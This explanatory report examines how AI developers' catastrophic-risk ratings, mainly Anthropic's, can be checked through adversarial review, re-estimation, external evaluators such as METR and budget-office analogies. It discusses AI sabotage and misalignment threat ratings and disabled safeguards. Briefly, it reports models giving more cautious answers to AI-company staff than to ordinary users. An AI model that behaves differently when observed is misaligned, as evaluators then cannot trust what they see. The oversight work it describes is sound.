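# Checking AI Developers' Risk Figures: Independent Re-estimation and Adversarial Review

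## What developers' AI risk figures are, and four ways to check them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish assessments of how likely those systems are to contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against their developer's intentions inside an organisation that relies on them. A risk figure is the level of risk the developer states in such an assessment. It can be a probability, a yearly rate, a multiple or a word such as "low". The developer has an interest in the answer, and such catastrophes are too rare for anyone to test the figure against a track record. Someone else therefore has to check the work, as outsiders have long done with budget forecasts, bank capital and the safety of nuclear plants.

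### The forms a risk figure takes

A probability is the easiest form to check, provided that the developer names the event and the period. A yearly rate is the number of events expected in a year, so unlike a probability it can be larger than one. A multiple compares the risk with the model to the risk without it, for example 1.5 times as high. It doesn't give the starting level, and 1.5 times one in a million is very different from 1.5 times one in ten. A word such as "high" places the risk at a level on a scale, and is about as informative as the developer's definitions of those levels.

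Whatever form a risk figure takes, a checker has to ask what the developer is comparing its models with. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates "marginal" from "absolute" risk in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company could truthfully report a tiny marginal risk even when the absolute risk is large. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the whole industry.

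### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rated four threats in words, and its summary table gives no probability ranges. It rated sabotage, in which an AI with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to help for individuals or small groups seeking known chemical or biological weapons. It rated help for better-resourced teams seeking novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and automated research that makes technical fields advance dangerously fast "very low".

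Just below that table, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low" for each of its priority threats. It therefore uses "low" both for the level above "very low" and for the bottom of the scale in general, which is confusing in practice. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger reviewing the next report wrote that automated research "stays at" low, although the February table had rated it "very low".

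According to a footnote, the sabotage that Anthropic worries about most would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This relative increase measures how bad the sabotage would be if it happened, not how likely it is.

The wording for this threat barely changed for months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models of summer 2025, almost exactly the February phrase. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company introduced in April 2026, then described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because the label was still "very low", outsiders could not tell from it whether the risk had risen by a tenth or fivefold.

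Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the period up to July 15, raised the company's rating of the threat it now calls "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". (Misalignment here means, roughly, a model working towards something its developer would object to.) According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reports that the claims on their own supported "very low", but that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. These explanations could both be true, since the incidents may have made the company less sure. But a one-word rating can't show whether the company's best estimate of the risk rose or the range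 of uncertainty around it widened.

The word also applied to slightly different things in the two reports. The February assessment centred on Claude Opus 4.6, and the August one on Mythos 5 and an unreleased, somewhat stronger system called Model 2. In February the threat included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but by August, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. Narrowing the threat should have lowered the rating, if anything, so the rise is probably real, though its size is unknown.

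In August, Anthropic also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons were not running on a large body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed this gap when it published the February verdict. The reasoning behind the verdict may have been sound, but the rating was wrong because it relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off.

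### What a checker can do with only a word

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. That seems true of the ratings above, but a checker can still do some checking when a rating is only a word.

A checker can ask the developer what range of probabilities a rating such as "low" covers, and what evidence would raise the rating by one level. If the developer won't answer, the checker can publish their own range and judge the evidence against that. Because the ratings are ordered, some conclusions can also be drawn without numbers. In August, Anthropic claimed that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz noticed that this risk is one part of the total, so the total can't be below "low", however small the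 other parts are.

A checker can also ask whether the evidence is strong enough to support the rating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this with Anthropic's February rating for automated research. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating of "very low", and it had several significant concerns about the rigour of the analysis. Such a finding doesn't show that the rating was wrong or what the right rating would have been.

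Developers sometimes commit to a threshold that is more precise than the rating. For automated research, Anthropic's threshold is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company judged in August that its models had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement they would have missed if they had checked only the rating.

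A checker can't compare a word like "low" with a numerical limit, or use it to work out how far apart two people's estimates are. Two people may both write "low" when one means 1 in 1,000 a year and the other means 1 in 50.

### Four kinds of check

One way to check a risk figure is adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for weak or optimistic steps in the developer's own argument. The review need not produce a new figure. METR's criticism of the February rating is one example. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide another in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe as relatively lightweight. A review like that is quick and cheap, but the reviewer mostly sees the evidence that the developer thought worth including.

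Recalculating the figure from the developer's own logs, test results and staff surveys goes further. It can expose arithmetic errors and debatable choices about what to count. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators used internal data to judge for themselves how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They reported that much of the evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what they found most informative. Access to the data therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, or that readers can follow how the checker reached the answer. Any bias in how the developer collected the data will also carry over into the new answer.

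A checker can instead build a separate model, with its own inputs and its own account of how harm comes about. This is called a shadow model when a regulator or other outsider builds and runs it to compare with the developer's. It is useful because the two models are less likely to share a mistake. Among these assessments, the closest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR set its own question, about AI agents operating inside companies without authorisation, and made a separate assessment, but this did not include a separate numerical model.

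Finally, one can ask a panel of forecasters or specialists. Each member gives a probability for the event, and someone combines the answers into one, which is called pooling. A panel can address questions that have hardly any data. But its members may all have read the same few reports, in which case twenty answers carry much less information than twenty independent ones would.

People can produce a second figure for the same quantity by recalculating it, using a separate model or asking a panel. This is re-estimation when those people do not answer to the developer.

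The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by function. "Confirmation" means examining the developer's own work by re-running its tests (replication), asking whether the tests measure what they should (methodology review) or tracing the reasoning from results to safety conclusions (holistic review). "Robustness" means that outsiders apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. "Supplementation" means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks.

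Reviewing the argument closely matches holistic review and includes some methodology review. The other matches are looser. Replication in the Forum's sense repeats tests on a model, but a risk figure also depends on things those tests don't measure, like how many people will attempt an attack. Building a separate risk model has a similar purpose to robustness. A panel has no close counterpart. Supplementation is barely a check, because an outsider who helped write an assessment would be reviewing their own work. A developer could arrange all of the Forum's assessments and still publish no risk estimate more exact than "low". The Forum acknowledges that holistic review has limits, one of which is that documents describe safeguards as designed and not as they actually run, as was the case with Anthropic's filters.

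### What developers have promised

Developers have promised little of this in writing. Stelling and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the public policies that describe how each company identifies and manages catastrophic risk. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 16% for risk identification, the group of criteria that includes risk modelling. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion in that group would score only 47%.

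Those group scores cover much more than outside validation of risk models, but the same study found mechanisms for independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero even on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the highest level of risk the decision-maker will accept. Without one, it is unclear what to compare a risk figure with.

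The scores measure written commitments, and developers can do more than they have committed to in writing. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025. Anthropic has since authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of its risk reports. It has also begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### A worked example

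The published ratings are words, so a made-up example is the easiest way to show how the checks work on numbers. The developer, the reviewer and every figure below are invented.

The developer estimates how many catastrophic attacks a year will succeed only because of its model. It multiplies the number of attempts a year to misuse the model by the share of attempts that get past its safeguards, and then by the uplift, which is the extra chance of success that the model gives someone attempting harm. The reviewer uses the same formula with different inputs.

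| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 20 |
| Share getting past both safeguards | 2% | 10% |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Expected events a year | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 0.02 (1 in 50) |

The developer's sum is 10 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.001, and the reviewer's is 20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02.

In the middle row, both parties accept that one safeguard fails 10% of the time and the other 20%. The developer assumes that the failures are independent, so an attempt beats both with probability 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. The reviewer thinks that anyone skilled enough to beat the stronger safeguard will also beat the weaker one, so 10% of attempts get through. This is the highest figure the two failure rates allow, since attempts can't beat both safeguards more often than they beat the stronger one.

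The tolerance is 0.005 events a year, or 1 in 200. The developer's estimate is a fifth of that and the reviewer's is four times it, so whether the model is acceptable depends on which estimate is used.

The figures 0.001 and 0.02 are rates, while "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 50" sound like probabilities, but the difference is tiny at this size. If events occur independently at a steady rate of r a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r), or about r − r²/2 when r is small. The reviewer's rate of 0.02 gives a probability of 0.0198, and the developer's 0.001 gives 0.0009995. The rate is slightly higher because it includes second and later events in the same year. For the same reason, it can never be lower than the probability, even if attacks come in clusters, so using the rate as the probability errs on the side of caution.

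The shortcut of reading a rate as a probability becomes less accurate as the expected number of events grows. Over ten years the reviewer would expect 0.2 events, but the chance of at least one is about 18%. At two events a year, the chance of at least one in a year would be 86%, while the shortcut would give an impossible 200%. For a single year at the reviewer's rate, the error is about 1%, which is small compared with the twentyfold difference between the reviewer's and the developer's figures.

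## Who should do the checking: lessons from budget scoring offices

The twentyfold difference in the worked example is no reason to believe the reviewer over the developer, since the reviewer may have seen too little of the evidence or may have a stake in a frightening answer. Governments have faced the same problem with their own budget forecasts. A finance ministry that forecasts strong growth can promise both lower taxes and a shrinking deficit, so many countries have an independent fiscal office make or check the forecast. This office is a public body that estimates what will happen to the budget but has no say over taxes or spending.

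### Three kinds of budget office

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. It starts with a baseline, a projection of revenue and spending over the next decade if existing laws mostly stay as they are. Its analysts then estimate how much each bill would change the budget from that baseline, and this difference is the bill's "score". For tax bills, the CBO has to use revenue estimates from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

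The CBO's score has some force because members of Congress can raise a "point of order", a procedural objection, against a bill that breaks budget limits. But under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress § 601*, the House and Senate Budget Committees, not the CBO, determine the estimates used to judge those objections.

The UK has outsiders make the official forecast. Before 2010 the Treasury produced it and the chancellor, the UK's finance minister, signed it off, as the Institute for Government explains. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) now makes at least two forecasts a year, and the government adopts them as its own for the annual Budget. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only two other national offices, in Belgium and the Netherlands, make the official forecast, while many of the rest publish an alternative to it.

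The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes the usual routine. The chancellor gives at least ten weeks' notice. The OBR forecasts the economy and the public finances on existing policies, then adds the effect of the measures the government plans to announce. Departments draft a costing for each measure, and the OBR examines it before deciding whether to certify it. For the autumn 2026 Budget, the Treasury sent its emerging package on September 25, and on October 2 the OBR gave the chancellor the first forecast that included it. The OBR says its staff asked for more information or changes on many of the draft costings, as they usually do.

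The OBR developed many of its economic models jointly with the Treasury, and officials in other departments run parts of the forecast. It is still independent because it has the final say over methods, judgements and what it publishes. Under the UK's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the Treasury can give the OBR guidance on matters such as timing but can't tell it how to forecast.

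| | CBO | OBR |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate, for four years | Chancellor, with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, for five years |
| Who can remove the head | Either house of Congress, by resolution | Chancellor, on listed grounds such as misconduct, with the committee's consent |
| Funding | Whatever Congress appropriates | About £6.4 million a year from the Treasury, set until March 2028 |
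| Right to information | Agencies must supply any available material that the director finds necessary | Access to all government information it reasonably needs, unless another law forbids disclosure |
| Publication | Sends the Budget Committees a yearly report, and posts its cost estimates online | Must publish every report it makes under its main duty |

Congress strengthened the CBO's right to information in September 2024. Before then, agencies could withhold material that the law barred them from disclosing. They now have to hand it over, provided that the CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency must.

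The Dutch CPB (the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis) also makes official forecasts. More unusually, before elections it estimates how each manifesto that parties submit would affect the budget and the economy, using the same baseline and methods for all of them. No law requires parties to take part, and the CPB relies on them for the details of their plans. It is part of the economics ministry, which provides most of its money and whose minister appoints its director, so its independence depends more on convention and ministerial rules than on a statute like the one that protects the OBR.

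### Whether independence reduces optimism

Official forecasts tend to be too optimistic. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared governments' forecasts with results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overestimated growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods.

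Any forecaster makes larger errors further ahead, but an unbiased forecaster's errors would still roughly cancel out. Frankel attributes the widening gap to wishful thinking, which has more room when uncertainty is greater. Three years ahead, the American and British forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, so their governments kept predicting that the deficits would disappear within three years.

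Wishful thinking needn't be the whole explanation. A finance ministry may publish an ambitious target to restrain other departments, and then miss it because they overspend. Frankel mentions this possibility himself. Such a ministry would look biased in his data even if its officials privately expected the actual result.

Frankel's most worrying finding is that euro countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, made especially optimistic forecasts in booms. He concludes that governments were meeting the target by adjusting the forecast instead of the budget. His test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rule, because the regression allows for an effect of booms only in countries under the rule, and he had already found that booms made forecasts more optimistic across the whole sample. But the effect was about twice as large in the countries under the rule. For each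 percentage point by which output was above trend, their two-year forecasts were more optimistic by 0.51% of GDP, compared with 0.26% across all countries.

Frankel's main evidence for independence is Chile, whose forecasts were not too optimistic on average. He credits the institutions Chile created in 2000, in which expert panels insulated from politicians estimate the long-run trends behind the budget. That is plausible, but his one-year budget data for Chile begin in 1977, and most of those years predate the panels. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Canada's government may have had a political motive for pessimism, because it may have wanted a cushion against missing its balanced-budget target.

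A comparison within the eurozone is more useful, because those governments shared the same deficit ceiling. Frankel and Schreger, in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found less bias in countries that had adopted certain national rules, particularly those with an independent institution providing the forecasts. This is still a correlation. A government willing to give up control of its forecast may have been more careful to begin with, and countries often reform their budgets in several ways at once. Frankel also cites research that found Dutch forecasts realistic but attributed this partly to a change in how the Netherlands sets its budget.

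In the UK, the OBR's forecasts can be compared with the Treasury's earlier ones, but the result depends on which years are included. HM Treasury has told Parliament that the OBR's forecasts have "typically been more accurate", citing an OBR working paper. That paper, *The OBR's forecast performance* (Atkins, 2023), reports that the OBR's average errors are larger than the Treasury's at every horizon because of the pandemic. Both statements can be true, because a forecaster can do better in most years and still have a worse average after one enormous shock. But accuracy is a poor test of independence here, since no forecaster could have seen the pandemic coming. The average direction of the errors is more relevant to political bias.

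On that measure, the OBR is still somewhat optimistic in the medium term. Its July 2025 review, as quoted by MNI, found that it had underestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points and overestimated it further ahead. Other UK forecasters, who have no budget to defend, showed the same pattern, so the optimism is probably not political. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors*, blame the OBR's errors on a forecasting model built in the 1970s. Whatever the cause, taking the forecast away from a minister and giving it to an independent office doesn't remove errors that the whole profession makes.

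A single large miss also needs taking apart before anyone draws a conclusion from it. In March 2024 the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, and the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) puts the actual figure at £152 billion. ICAEW's *OBR forecast evaluation* breaks down the £65 billion gap:

| Source of the difference | Effect on borrowing |
|---|---|
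| Economic factors that raised tax receipts | −£19bn |
| Higher debt interest | +£18bn |
| Other revenue overestimated | +£21bn |
| Other spending underestimated | +£20bn |
| Policy changes after the forecast | +£25bn |

The last row is hardly a forecasting error. The law requires the OBR to work from the government's stated policies and bars it from considering alternatives, so it couldn't have allowed for what a new government would do after the July 2024 election. Without that row, the miss would still have been large, at £40 billion.

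### Ways around a good score

A government that dislikes its score can change the baseline against which the office measures its plans. Suppose a tax cut costing $400 billion a year is about to expire, and Congress wants to extend it for ten years. The extension costs $4 trillion compared with current law, under which the tax cut ends, but nothing compared with current policy, under which today's taxes continue. Government debt ends up the same either way. In 2025, Senate Republicans used a current-policy baseline for their bill extending the 2017 tax cuts, which made the extension appear to cost nothing.

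Their argument had some merit. The usual baseline already departs from current law by assuming that certain spending programmes and excise taxes will continue past their expiry dates, so someone could reasonably want the same treatment for other taxes. But switching baselines for a particular bill can make a tax cut look cheap when Congress first passes it, because it is temporary, and free when Congress extends it, because it already exists.

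The timing of tax and spending changes can also make a score look better. The UK's main budget rule currently applies to the financial year 2029–30. The OBR described the tax increases in the November 2025 Budget as "backloaded", while spending rose in every year. Redwood (2026), in *The OBR does not help control debt and deficits*, complains that one of the increases brings in a large sum in its first year, the year the rule applies to, and half as much in later years. Redwood is a Conservative peer attacking a Labour government, and the OBR's description supports him on the timing but not on the motive. The OBR has to assume that a tax rise planned for after the next election will happen, so even a perfect forecast on that assumption could leave the public with the wrong impression.

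Open pressure on the office is harder to find. The OBR said in its annual report that ministers, advisers and officials put it under no pressure to change its analysis in 2025–26. But events that year showed how exposed a small office can be. The press speculated about the forecast before the November Budget, but the OBR stayed silent until afterwards, when its chair wrote to the Treasury Committee to correct the record. On Budget day, outsiders opened the forecast early through a fault in the OBR's website, and the chair resigned within a week.

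The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor. The Treasury Committee can veto a nominee, but it couldn't make the Treasury name one. It approved the new chair only in July 2026. In the meantime, the Treasury published the OBR's March forecast on the government's website for security reasons. The OBR's founders had wanted it to have its own website partly to demonstrate its independence.

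Politicians can also act without a score. In September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without an accompanying OBR forecast. The OBR's *Information on preparatory work for the mini budget* shows that the office had already drafted one, which projected a year-long recession and average borrowing £21.8 billion a year higher than in its March forecast.

Under a 2024 law, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a report before ministers announce any measure above a certain size, except temporary measures in an emergency. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and cost the measure anyway. The British government, like the US Congress, can still go ahead with a policy that scores badly, but it is now much harder for the government to do so before anyone has seen the score.

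### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Budget forecasters soon find out how wrong they were. The OBR makes new forecasts twice a year, and it could compare its March 2024 borrowing forecast with the actual figure a little over a year later. In the worked example, waiting for outcomes would do very little to show whether the developer's or the reviewer's figure is more accurate. The chance of ten years without a catastrophic attack is 99% at the developer's rate and 82% at the reviewer's, so ten such years would favour the developer's figure by a factor of only 1.2. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 158 years without a catastrophic attack, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

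Data for checking risk figures are also harder to get. Anyone can download the national accounts and build a rival budget forecast, which is how the OBR knows that its errors resemble everyone else's. Many of the inputs to a risk figure are in the developer's own logs and test results. A legal right to information is useful to a budget office, but a checker of risk figures can do very little without access, whether by law or by contract.

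These differences are so large that we shouldn't expect an independent risk office to build a track record like the OBR's, so the case for one has to rest on how it works. Some features of the budget offices don't depend on frequent outcomes, and the most valuable is probably a fixed baseline. Suppose the developer in the worked example releases six models in turn, keeps them all available, and reports that each adds 0.001 events a year to the risk from those already released. Each addition is well below the tolerance of 0.005, but together they add 0.006, which exceeds it. This is the current-policy trick again, and it works because each new score includes earlier decisions in the baseline. A checker can prevent it by fixing the baseline in advance, for example as a world in which the developer had released none of these models, and by reporting the running total alongside each addition.

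The OBR has to explain its main assumptions and the main risks to its forecast in every report. A risk checker could publish a similar explanation for most inputs, such as the assumed number of attempts a year. But a detailed account of how attackers get past the safeguards might help other attackers, so the checker would have to limit that part to a smaller group.

The score also has to arrive before the decision. A reviewer who finds a risk of 1 in 50 after the model is in use has to ask the developer to withdraw a product, which is much harder than asking it to wait. The OBR's ten weeks would be a long time in AI development, so a checker might need to prepare most of the estimate in advance and update it for each model. The British rule for missing scores also seems worth copying. If the developer didn't ask for an estimate, the checker would produce one anyway and tell whoever oversees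 the developer.

Frankel's finding about deficit ceilings suggests that a numerical limit on risk could make developers' own figures less reliable unless someone else makes the estimate or can reject it. A developer that must stay below 1 in 200 to release a model has a stronger reason to report 1 in 1,000, and it can reach that figure by changing an assumption about its safeguards instead of improving them. The budget evidence for independence is only correlational, but it is strongest in the comparable case, where governments faced a fixed limit and some had given up control of the forecast.

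Even if the catastrophe never happens, a checker can regularly review some of the inputs to past estimates. A year of logs would provide some evidence about whose assumed number of attempts was closer, although only from detected attempts. Repeated attacks by a test team could show whether the two safeguards tend to fail together. Different assumptions about this account for a fivefold difference between the estimates. The OBR must assess its own accuracy every year, and its non-executive members must appoint an outsider to review its work at least once every five years. A risk checker could review the inputs on the same timetable, but the overall rate of catastrophe would remain almost untested.

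## Access, payment and publication terms for outside AI evaluators

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal right to the data behind a forecast, but an outside evaluator of AI models usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. The terms of that agreement determine which inputs to a risk figure the evaluator can test and how much of the result others can read.

### What a checker needs to see

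In the worked example, the reviewer needs different material for each input. Logs of detected misuse help estimate the number of attempts, and trials of people working with and without the model help estimate the uplift. To estimate the share of attempts that get past both safeguards, the reviewer needs the raw test results, including which attacks beat which safeguard. A summary isn't enough, because failure rates of 10% and 20% fit the developer's 2% and the reviewer's 10% equally well. In a test of 1,000 attacks, about 20 would beat both safeguards under the developer's assumption and 100 under the reviewer's.

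The checker also needs the unredacted version of the developer's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Because a factor of 2 is Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, the public version left out the most important qualification.

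In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Staff can explain what a number in a log means and which documents matter.

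Outside evaluators do not always get to use the models that a company runs internally but has not released. For METR's pilot in early 2026, the four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. In its later assessment at Anthropic, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, but according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. The later assessment was deeper in most other respects, so a list of what the evaluators saw is more informative than a phrase like "employee-like access".

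An evaluator who works like an employee can get distorted evidence. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the models thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that models tended to give more cautious answers to staff of AI companies. An evaluator using a staff account may therefore see more cautious answers than ordinary users get, which is a reason to ask for logs of ordinary use as well.

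Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, lists seven kinds of security risk from such access, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. It describes a standoff in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, and evaluators then lack the information to do the job properly.

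Evaluators are targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill on it. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. METR also limits what its own staff know. The confidentiality policy described in METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

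### Vetoes and redactions

A developer with a veto can stop a review from being published. The damage this does depends mostly on whether the public knows the review exists. Suppose a review comes out favourable 90% of the time when a risk figure is sound and 30% of the time when it isn't, and a reader starts out at even odds. One favourable review should raise the reader's confidence in the figure to 75%. Now suppose the developer quietly commissions three independent reviews and publishes just one favourable review. It will get at least one favourable review 99.9% of the time if the figure is sound, and about 66% of the time if it isn't. A reader who knew about this practice should be only about 60% confident after seeing the published review. If the developer had to announce every review before it started, readers would notice the missing ones and take them into account.

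A right to redact is less drastic, since the reviewer's conclusion can still be published. But readers need to know whether the developer redacted anything, and whether the conclusion depends on what it removed. Otherwise they can't tell a reviewer who had little evidence from one who had plenty but couldn't publish it.

### How METR's terms with Anthropic changed

Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR (2026) also had the unredacted text for its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which discusses the redactions made for the public version.

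Counting redactions can mislead because a developer can withhold just as much by leaving evidence out of a report. The May 2026 review of the section on automated research is an example. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

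METR usefully published both the original and updated versions of that review. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, and if METR had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned what was wrong with the first version of the report.

The October 20, 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues came with the clearest statement of the older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after feedback but changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. That is reassuring about this review, but it can't show whether the reviewers wrote more cautiously because they knew about the veto.

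Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access and said that METR would publish the results. This newer arrangement was already well under way when the October review came out. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equaled about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

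As written, the terms for the resulting assessment, published on November 5, were narrower. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, in line with the approach to risk assessment it had set out on October 14. According to Brinsa, METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

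METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right of redaction to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was subject to a veto but lost no material, and it drew on a single document. The embedded team saw confidential data throughout the company, and its assessment lost most of its best evidence even though no one had a veto over it. The more an evaluator sees, the more there is to redact, so deeper access can make an assessment better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

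Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This is plausible, since the assessment covered how Anthropic speeds up its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR didn't endorse the company's reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

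Before the assessment came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's rule is hard for outsiders to check because the same evidence can be both proprietary and embarrassing, and only the company and the evaluator can see why the company redacted it.

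Developers can protect confidential evidence while withholding less from readers. In the worked example, if the developer let the reviewer publish only the final figure of 1 in 50, readers would have two numbers twenty times apart and no way to choose between them. If the reviewer could also publish the three inputs, readers would learn that a factor of five comes from whether the safeguards fail together, and other security specialists could assess that without seeing the secret test results. A developer could also show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they drew the same conclusion from it.

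### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues for this approach because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, which tests through an external interface can't reveal. GovAI also argues that embedding allows stronger security controls, and the evaluator does have less reason to copy sensitive data onto its own systems. If evaluators work on the developer's equipment, though, the developer may be able to see what they are looking at, so the terms should cover the privacy of their notes and drafts.

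GovAI examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. The first six are convenient for describing what METR did at Anthropic.

| Design question | METR's assessment of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Information gathering | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests |
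| Duration | About eleven weeks |
| Timing | Work from August to October, published in November |
| Terms of engagement | No payment from Anthropic, and METR controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Disclosure | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Escalation terms set out what evaluators should do with an urgent concern, for instance if they find a serious danger and the staff they deal with won't act on it. For a risk figure, these terms need to be settled in advance. A reviewer who estimates the risk at 1 in 50 when the tolerance is 1 in 200 should already know who will be told and how soon, and shouldn't have to wait for a publication review before raising it.

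GovAI recommends that developers start hosting such assessments now and make them continuous, with clear escalation mechanisms and detailed reports at least every quarter. A quarterly timetable would be an improvement, because METR published its review of Anthropic's case on automated research almost four months after July 15, the date of the models it covered, when any decision about using those models was long past.

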